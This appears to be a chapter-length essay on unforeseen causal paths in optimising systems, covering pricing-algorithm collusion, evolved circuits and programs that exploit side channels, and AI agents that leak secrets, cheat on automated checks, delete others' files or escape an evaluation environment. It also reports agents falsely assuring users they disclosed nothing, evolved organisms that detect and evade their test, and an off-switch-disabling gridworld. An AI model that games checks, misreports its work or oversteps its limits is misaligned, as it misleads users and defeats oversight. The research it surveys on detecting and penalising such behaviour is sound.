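In the pricing experiments, each seller's program learns from experience what tends to happen after it charges a given price, without predicting the other program's learning steps. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) put two Q-learners in a simulated market where each product cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each program chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and stored only the previous period's prices. The programs chose at random at first and experimented less over time.

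The researchers measured success by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs ended up between 70% and 90% of the way to monopoly. For the two shops, 85% would mean earning $35.40 each. In the setting that the researchers studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

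To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels over several periods. In one example, the rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Cutting its price reduced the forced program's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs went below the reduced price before raising their prices again. This makes sense as a punishment, but would be unlikely if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point.

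### Language models that set prices

Those Q-learners typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and few real shops could wait that long. Language models, by contrast, come already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in essentially the same market for 300 periods and instructed them to maximise long-run profit. Each copy received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own notes from the previous period.

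Prices rose above the competitive level in both versions of the experiment. In one, the instructions repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. In the other, the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume, and prices were lower. Neither set of instructions suggested colluding or retaliating. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and average profit was 43% of the way.

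Fish and colleagues also rewound GPT-4's runs and replaced the model's notes. A note about avoiding price wars raised its next price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. This is good evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices up. The evidence that the model punished price cuts is weaker. With the profit-focused instructions, it tended to follow a competitor's 10-cent cut with a cut of about one cent, far less than the Q-learners' response. That estimate also comes from prices the models chose themselves, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced the cut.

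The models could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites studies of other forms of coordination. In one, firms run by language models divided product markets between them without communicating. In another, platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

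### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. Nobody had published which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because a station's decision to adopt might also depend on local conditions that affect its margin, they used adoption by the brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

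In a 2021 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software were just better at judging what drivers would pay, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. In the 2020 working paper, they found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. This pattern suggests that the software raised margins through the way the stations responded to each other, but it does not show whether they punished price cuts or failed to discover that cuts would be profitable.

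### High prices by mistake

A program can keep its price high because it never learned that a lower one would earn more. Suppose one of the two shops tried $4.50 early on, while its rival was charging $3, and earned $27. Both shops now charge $6 and earn $36. If the shop tried $4.50 again, it would earn $40.50, but its software still records $27 for that price and has stopped experimenting. The rival's software may be stuck in the same way, so both prices can stay high without either shop deterring the other from cutting its price.

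Abada and Lambin (2023) made this criticism in *Artificial Intelligence* after simulating algorithms that operate batteries. They argue that what looks like collusion can come from poor exploration rather than sophistication. If so, better software may lower prices. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report simulations in which more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, as a shop that knew about the $40.50 would.

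*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that prices set by Q-learning can become fixed above the competitive level once experimentation ends. It attributes these prices to several kinds of strategy, including some that punish price cuts and others that are "naive collusion".

Even software that does no strategic reasoning can reach high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, leave out their rivals' prices, and then charge whatever looks most profitable. If the firms start by trying prices in a similar range, they all end up above the competitive level. If the two shops' prices have always moved together, for example, each shop has lost only one sale for every dollar it added to its price, although it would lose two by raising its price alone. Because it ignores the other's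 price, each shop overestimates how much it can charge and picks the monopoly price of $6.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices *genuine* collusion if rewards and punishments sustain them and *spurious* if the programs are merely missing a chance to earn more. Two checks distinguish them:

- Force one program to cut its price and see whether the other punishes it.
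- Retrain the programs without memory, or make them care only about current profit. Punishment then cannot deter a price cut, so genuinely collusive prices should fall.

The 2020 Q-learners passed both checks. When they gave future profits little weight, for instance, their profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse price grid could account for most of the remaining gain. Programs that explored differently failed the checks. They started with profit estimates that were too high for every price, and switched to another price whenever one earned less than estimated. Their prices stayed high even without memory, and they did not punish price cuts. In the same market, memoryless programs that explored at random settled at the lowest available price above cost.

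The 2020 programs also learned to punish price increases, even though these do a rival no harm. Calvano and colleagues call this puzzling but still count it as genuine collusion. It suggests that the programs learned to react to any departure from the usual prices without understanding why undercutting matters. Such strategies may also work less well outside training. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which collusion broke down when researchers moved trained programs to a new market.

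### Prices raised without an agreement

Calvano and colleagues noted in 2020 that competition law typically targets explicit agreements between competitors. Sellers whose software independently reaches high prices have made no such agreement, whether the collusion is genuine or spurious. The economist Timo Klein, quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned that self-taught collusion may be very difficult to prosecute because a business may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned.

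The way sellers choose their pricing software can still create legal risk. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's warning against adopting a pricing algorithm on the understanding that competitors will use it too and that it will help stabilise prices. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The speech puts pressure on firms to understand their pricing software, but it does not make raising prices without an agreement illegal.

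Researchers disagree about whether the law should depend on what causes high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes the view that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning process produced them. It also cites Jason Hartline's 2026 argument that some of these cases are better understood as unilateral non-competitive behaviour than as collusion. A 2024 proposal would require each seller to show that its own algorithm behaves competitively. In principle, such a rule could also catch the shop stuck at $6, which a regulator looking for agreements or punishments would miss.

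## Physical and software channels the designers did not foresee

Designers can easily foresee that one shop's price will affect a rival's price, but they have discovered some other causal paths only after a system had used them. Such a path is a *side channel*, an unintended or unmodeled causal path from a system's actions to a variable.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip called a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. The evolutionary algorithm could set the 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. It had to find a configuration that output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock or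 other timing component, and each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones' cycles.

The algorithm started with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst t to get a reading i_t. The score was

fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ Σ i_t (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ i_t (10 kHz bursts)|.

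Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so with both constants equal to 1, these useless circuits got a positive score and evolution could not get past them.

Each new generation consisted of the previous generation's best configuration and 49 others made by recombining and mutating high-scoring ones. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

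To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every wired path to the output. Only about half of the cells had one. He then fixed cells at constant values, an intervention in the sense defined earlier, and looked for the largest set he could fix without harming the circuit. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells, but some of those 32 had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed.

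A diagram of the wiring would have wrongly ruled out an influence that Thompson could measure. He suggested that the cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis found that they lay on or beside the routes of timing-critical signals and probably fine-tuned the delays. Changing one variable at a time can miss an influence that the diagram omits. Some cells had so small an effect that the automatic test missed it when holding them fixed one at a time, although holding all of them fixed together did noticeable harm.

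The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon it had evolved on. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same type. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but not when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows.

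### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar experiment, in which the algorithm set programmable switches that connected ten transistors. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces its own steady signal. Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise, to give evolution a starting point. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators.

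Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. The board's printed tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs.

The radio used an unforeseen *input* channel. The computers' signals affected the circuit, but the circuit did not affect the computers. An unforeseen *output* channel runs from a system's actions to a variable that its designers thought it could not change. Shielding the laboratory from radio waves would close the input channel but would not stop a program from deleting a file.

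An input channel can increase what a system controls without adding to its possible actions, just as seeing the hidden coin gave an agent empowerment over the remote bit.

Layzell's circuits also came to depend on equipment that nobody regarded as part of them. Some stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he used to observe them, because current had been flowing to ground through it. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation. Other circuits stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

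Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not produce a new sensor in this way, because its programmer has to specify in advance how the environment can affect the circuit. This is true within the simulated world, but the simulation runs on a real computer, and evolved programs have used its files, memory and bugs in ways the designers did not foresee.

### Evolved programs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Many of them show only that an objective was badly chosen. For example, creatures rewarded for average speed over ten seconds evolved to be tall and fall over. Their designers had overlooked this strategy, but it affected only the creature's own movement. Three other anecdotes involve an indirect path.

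In one case, an algorithm evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that candidate and to every candidate scored after it, so the deletion raised the candidate's score but gave it no advantage over those later ones.

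The second example comes from a 1997 university course in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

In the third, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. But the test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. After Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test and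 then replicated faster outside it. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

| System | What it could set | Unforeseen path | What the path reached | Did this raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | Configuration of 100 cells | Electrical coupling between unwired neighbours | Output voltage | Yes |
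| Evolved radio | Switches between transistors | Radio signals, through an accidental aerial | Output voltage | Yes |
| Program repair | The candidate's code | File system | Files used for scoring | Yes, for its peers too |
| Five-in-a-row player | Its next move | Opponents' memory | Whether opponents crashed | Yes |
| Digital organisms | Their replication behaviour | Fixed inputs that identified the test | The experimenter's decision to eliminate them | Yes, they survived |

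Like the recommender that only counts clicks, none of these systems needed to represent the path it used.

### Covert channels and disturbed memory

People can also use such a path deliberately. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data on. Even if the customer blocks its messages and its access to files, the program can alternate between heavy and light computation, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from how quickly its own work gets done. Lampson called this a *covert channel*, meaning one that nobody intended for transferring information.

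Even a slow, noisy covert channel can matter. Suppose the program can signal one bit a second in this way, with a 10% chance of error. This channel has the same error rate as the remote bit in the empowerment example, so its capacity is about 0.53 bits a second. With suitable error correction, the program could send a 256-bit encryption key in about eight minutes.

Computer memory provides a physical example. A common type of memory chip stores each bit as electric charge, which leaks away and needs refreshing many times a second. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that reading one row of cells repeatedly can make the neighbouring rows lose charge faster. If a cell loses too much before the next refresh, its bit flips. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

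A program can therefore change data that the operating system does not allow it to write, just by reading its own. The operating system's rules work only if reading one address has no effect on another. As with Thompson's cells, the physical layout of the chip creates a causal link that the logical description omits.

### What agents reveal and damage

Software agents built on language models can browse websites, run commands and send messages, so they have many more possible side channels than a ten-transistor circuit. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied an unforeseen output channel in agents that browse the web. An agent first learned something private about its user on one website, then carried out a task on another. There it could choose between options tied to particular secrets and a general option that revealed nothing. The user had told it not to disclose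 personal details to any website.

For example, an agent might read in a staff directory that its user is a clinician, then visit another site with separate resource collections for clinicians, developers, educators and a general audience. If the agent opens the clinicians' collection, the site's operator can infer the user's occupation from the site's log.

Let S be the secret, O the choice that the site records, and V everything else the site already knows. Shahriar and colleagues define a side channel as present when, for some secrets s and s′ and some choice o,

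Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v).

The site needs no access to the agent's memory, because the secret affects the agent's choice and the choice appears in the log.

In tests of six models over 9,760 sessions, agents that held a secret chose the matching option 61.1% of the time. In the clinician example, random choice among the four options would give 25%. Some agents wrote in their own memory that they must not share the secret, but this helped little, and they still revealed it in 56.7% of those sessions. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message wrongly assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

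The general option completed the task equally well, so the leak was unnecessary. But it may not have been entirely accidental, since a model could choose the clinicians' collection because it seems more useful to a clinician. Because the researchers built the websites for the experiment, 61.1% is not an estimate of how often agents leak secrets in ordinary browsing.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents in a live laboratory setting email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. One agent tried to protect a secret contained in an email but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely, without properly checking that the secret was gone. This changed far more than the agent needed to and may have left the secret in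 place. The paper also reports unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads in experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round to pass an automated check. When it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Many agents also copied a cheat when the record showed that it had been rejected. Agents were later given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

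An agent's submission therefore affected its teammates' later work as well as its own result. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That comparison alone does not show who influenced whom, but the experiments that changed only what agents saw in the record are stronger evidence that exposure caused the cheating.

### How often agents cheat

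The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among recent models, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

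The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

According to Faisal, these figures cover tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. They are therefore not rates of unforeseen influence, though some of the cases do involve an indirect effect on other people. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The harm to that team was a side effect of doing the task.

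In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation left their intended environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluator METR investigated the incident in August.

Rates of cheating also depend heavily on what researchers count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes that involved cheating made up 15.4% of all attempts, or 37.1% of passes. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts.

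Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, in increasingly strict terms. The strictest prompt reduced their measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more than before. So forbidding the channels a designer knows about can leave others in use.

To detect cheating, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review agents' reasoning and actions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more reliable by building loopholes into tasks so that software can tell when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes,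 but it cannot count uses of channels nobody knew about.

### What collections of cases can show

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They had asked for surprising results, and nobody knows how many ordinary experiments the contributors had also run, so the collection cannot show how common such surprises are. They would be fairly common if the 32 cases came from 1,000 experiments, but very rare if they came from a million.

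Catalogues of incidents with current agents have the same limitation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, but does not give the number of tasks agents completed without incident. OraCore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour among more than 180,000 transcripts shared by users on X. That is about 0.4%, but people may be more likely to share a conversation when something strange happens in it.

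A single well-documented case can show that a path exists. Thompson needed only one circuit to show that unwired cells can matter, and Shapira and colleagues note that one concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. The cases also have little in common, ranging from radio waves and file deletion to memory limits and the choice of a web page, so a designer who blocks all of these channels has little reason to think there are no others.

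Collections of cases are also weak evidence of how often unforeseen influence serves a system's goal. All five evolved systems in the table benefited from the unforeseen path, but researchers often investigate because a score is suspiciously good. Suppose unforeseen effects that raise a score are as common as those that do not, and researchers notice half of the first kind and 1% of the second. Then 98% of the effects they notice would be ones that raise the score. METR's catalogue covers only agents that acted deliberately against their users' intentions, so it excludes accidental effects. By-products that leave the score unchanged could therefore be much more common than the published cases suggest.

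## Penalties for side effects

Designers cannot list every side effect in advance, so a more general remedy than forbidding known channels is to penalize the agent for the changes it causes. Suppose the recommender's reward in the posts example is its clicks minus λ times the rise in agitation above the 10% that calm posts produce, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Calm posts cause no rise, so their reward is still 0.32. Outrage posts raise agitation by 0.5, so their reward is 0.46 − 0.5λ, which is less than 0.32 once λ exceeds 0.28.

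The threshold is the same in the altered version of the example, where clicks depend only on the post, because outrage posts bring the same extra clicks and agitation as before. A penalty can therefore prevent by-products as well as influence that serves the objective. But a penalty weight that works for one set of options may fail for another. In the original version with λ = 0.3, calm posts score 0.32 and outrage posts score 0.31. If the platform adds fury posts, which agitate 90% of users and get 0.565 clicks, they score 0.565 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.325, so the recommender switches from calm posts to fury posts.

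This penalty names the variable it protects. Researchers have mostly looked for penalties that cover side effects nobody has named. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of such a penalty into two choices. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − λ d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state after action a_t, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state and d is a measure of distance between them. Because the penalty trades off against the reward, an agent can still do some damage when the task requires it. A flat ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, since it would have to break eggs. A penalty of the right size allows the omelette but deters the agent from knocking over a vase to save a few seconds.

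### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a certain square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the sushi. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, and the agent is penalized even if it did nothing. It therefore takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. They call this behavior *interference*.

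An *inaction* baseline avoids the problem by comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalised for it. However, this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own useful work, a behaviour called *offsetting*. In another of the simulated worlds, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Suppose the penalty is one point for every step in which the vase is whole but would otherwise be broken. An agent that leaves the vase safe for the last 15 steps earns 35 points, while one that collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt earns almost 50. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more alarming example, in which an AI cures cancer and then takes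 steps to keep the annual number of deaths the same as before.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe and brings no further penalty, while putting it back would bring a new one.

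| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Sushi | Rescued vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | Takes it from the customer | Leaves it safe |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | Leaves it alone | Puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped its last action | Leaves it alone | Leaves it safe |

Some distance measures change these typical results. For instance, a measure that counts only irreversible losses adds no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, so the agent has nothing to offset.

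The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. When it eventually breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the baseline includes the breakage. An *inaction rollout* addresses this by simulating several steps of doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, then comparing the two futures.

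Rollouts do not help where doing nothing is dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent driving a car might conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, doing nothing always ends in a crash. Spilling a passenger's coffee would then bring no penalty, because the coffee would spill in the baseline too. A better default would be to keep following the road, but they note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

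### Measuring the distance

An obvious measure of distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the *reachability* of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in y, and it is multiplied by γ for each step the agent needs to get there. With γ = 1, it is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y. The *unreachability* penalty is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). Its weakness is that any irreversible change brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

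*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, averages the loss of reachability over every state s in the set of states S:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Suppose an agent moves on a grid of four squares, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. A vase stands in B and breaks if the agent enters. The agent is in A and wants to reach D, which takes two steps through either B or C. There are seven possible states, because the agent can be in any square if the vase is broken but only in A, C or D if it is whole. With γ = 1, the agent can reach all seven states from A while the vase is whole. If it steps into B, it can reach only the four with a broken vase, so the penalty is 3/7, or 0.43. If it steps into C, it can still reach all seven, so the penalty is 0. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.39 for B and 0.06 for C, where there is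 now a penalty because moving to C puts some states further away.

Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R_i, which need not include the one the designer really cares about. Q_i(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing R_i. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

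Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

In the four-square grid, one auxiliary goal gives a point for reaching C with the vase intact, and another gives a point for reaching D. Each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9.

| First action from A | Value of the goal in C | Value of the goal in D | Penalty | Penalty / Scale |
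|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Step to B, breaking the vase | 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Step to C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

If the goal in D were the only auxiliary goal, both steps would receive a penalty of 0.09 and the vase would make no difference. AUP therefore protects something only if at least one auxiliary goal depends on it. Turner and colleagues defend the method by arguing that most goals are connected. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably also keep its ability to pursue the right one, once the designers have corrected its reward.

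AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off, which counts as a gain because the agent can achieve nothing once it is off. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from improving things.

Penalising a fall in empowerment would be a poor substitute for either measure. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent could destroy one option, create another and leave its empowerment unchanged.

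### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues compared these designs in five small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, undoing its rescue of a vase, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Worlds passed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 3 | Off-switch, vase |
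| AUP, starting-state baseline | 3 | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction baseline | 4 | Vase |
| AUP, charging only for losses | 4 | Off-switch |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, no rollouts | 4 | Off-switch |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, with rollouts | 5 | None |

The agent without rollouts failed because shutdown came one step too late to affect the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the agent stays on, and future points are discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch yields 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it yields 249, so the penalty for disabling it right away is only 1. A rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing ends in shutdown, which makes the penalty larger.

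Five random auxiliary rewards were enough, which supports the idea that abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, at least in worlds this small. Reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every auxiliary ability, so an agent with penalty weight λ earned 1 − λ for finishing and never finished if λ was above 1.

Krakovna and colleagues ran their own comparison and scored each agent from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the ideal. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and AUP both scored close to 1 in the sushi, vase and crate worlds. With the starting-state baseline, both scored 0 in the sushi world. Unreachability scored 0 in the crate world with every baseline. For each penalty, however, the researchers picked the λ that did best on a safety score hidden from the agent. Designers who had such a score for a real task could put it into the reward and would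 not need a general penalty.

Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife environment is a much harder test. It is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that don't affect its reward. Agents trained without a penalty reduced their side effects by 30% to 50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on the task, but further training did not make them safer. A penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state worked badly wherever new life appeared at random. As in the sushi problem, an agent with this penalty in an otherwise empty region would destroy the "spawners" that produce new cells to stop them from changing the board.

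*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The reward came from a small neural network trained to compress what the agent saw while moving at random, so it contained no information about the task or green cells.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
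| Create patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns among random spawners | 39% | 111% |

The penalty did not always reduce the agent's reward, perhaps because it happened to guide learning. But the crude starting-state penalty reduced side effects more than AUP did in two of the three tasks without spawners, though with some loss of reward. AUP's clear advantage was in the world that changed by itself, where the crude penalty usually left the agent with no reward. These agents were tested in the same levels they had trained on. The agent stopped moving when Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough.

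Choosing λ is therefore a large part of the problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite number of cases. This method would have helped with the fury posts if someone could have recognised the resulting agitation as undesirable and reported it.

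### Office agents in 2026

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures the side effects of language-model agents on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program compares the agent's actions with that list. For example, permission to reply to a customer does not cover commenting on the linked internal ticket, and permission to move one meeting does not cover cancelling the series.

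Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this figure is somewhat misleading. In 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agent should ask which one, and because there is no goal to check, the benchmark counts every run of these tasks as a success. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

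The models did worst on ambiguous requests. They acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, although their instructions told them to ask. The rate of unauthorised changes was 11.0% in tasks that tempted the agent to do something extra, 7.8% where it could confuse one item with another, and 6.5% where an authorised change could spread to other people. These changes were about twice as common when the item belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another program, as when it stood alone or only involved outside recipients.

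Success rates were a poor guide to how often models made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.1% and 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%. All these models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's tracker, so current models may have different rates.

A list of permitted changes requires no baseline or measure of distance. But someone has to write one for every task, which is the work a general penalty is supposed to save. The list also doesn't account for severity, so a harmless extra comment counts as much as a confidential email sent to the wrong customer. The benchmark does separately report whether anyone outside the organisation could see the change. Three human reviewers agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 changes for which they reached a clear majority.

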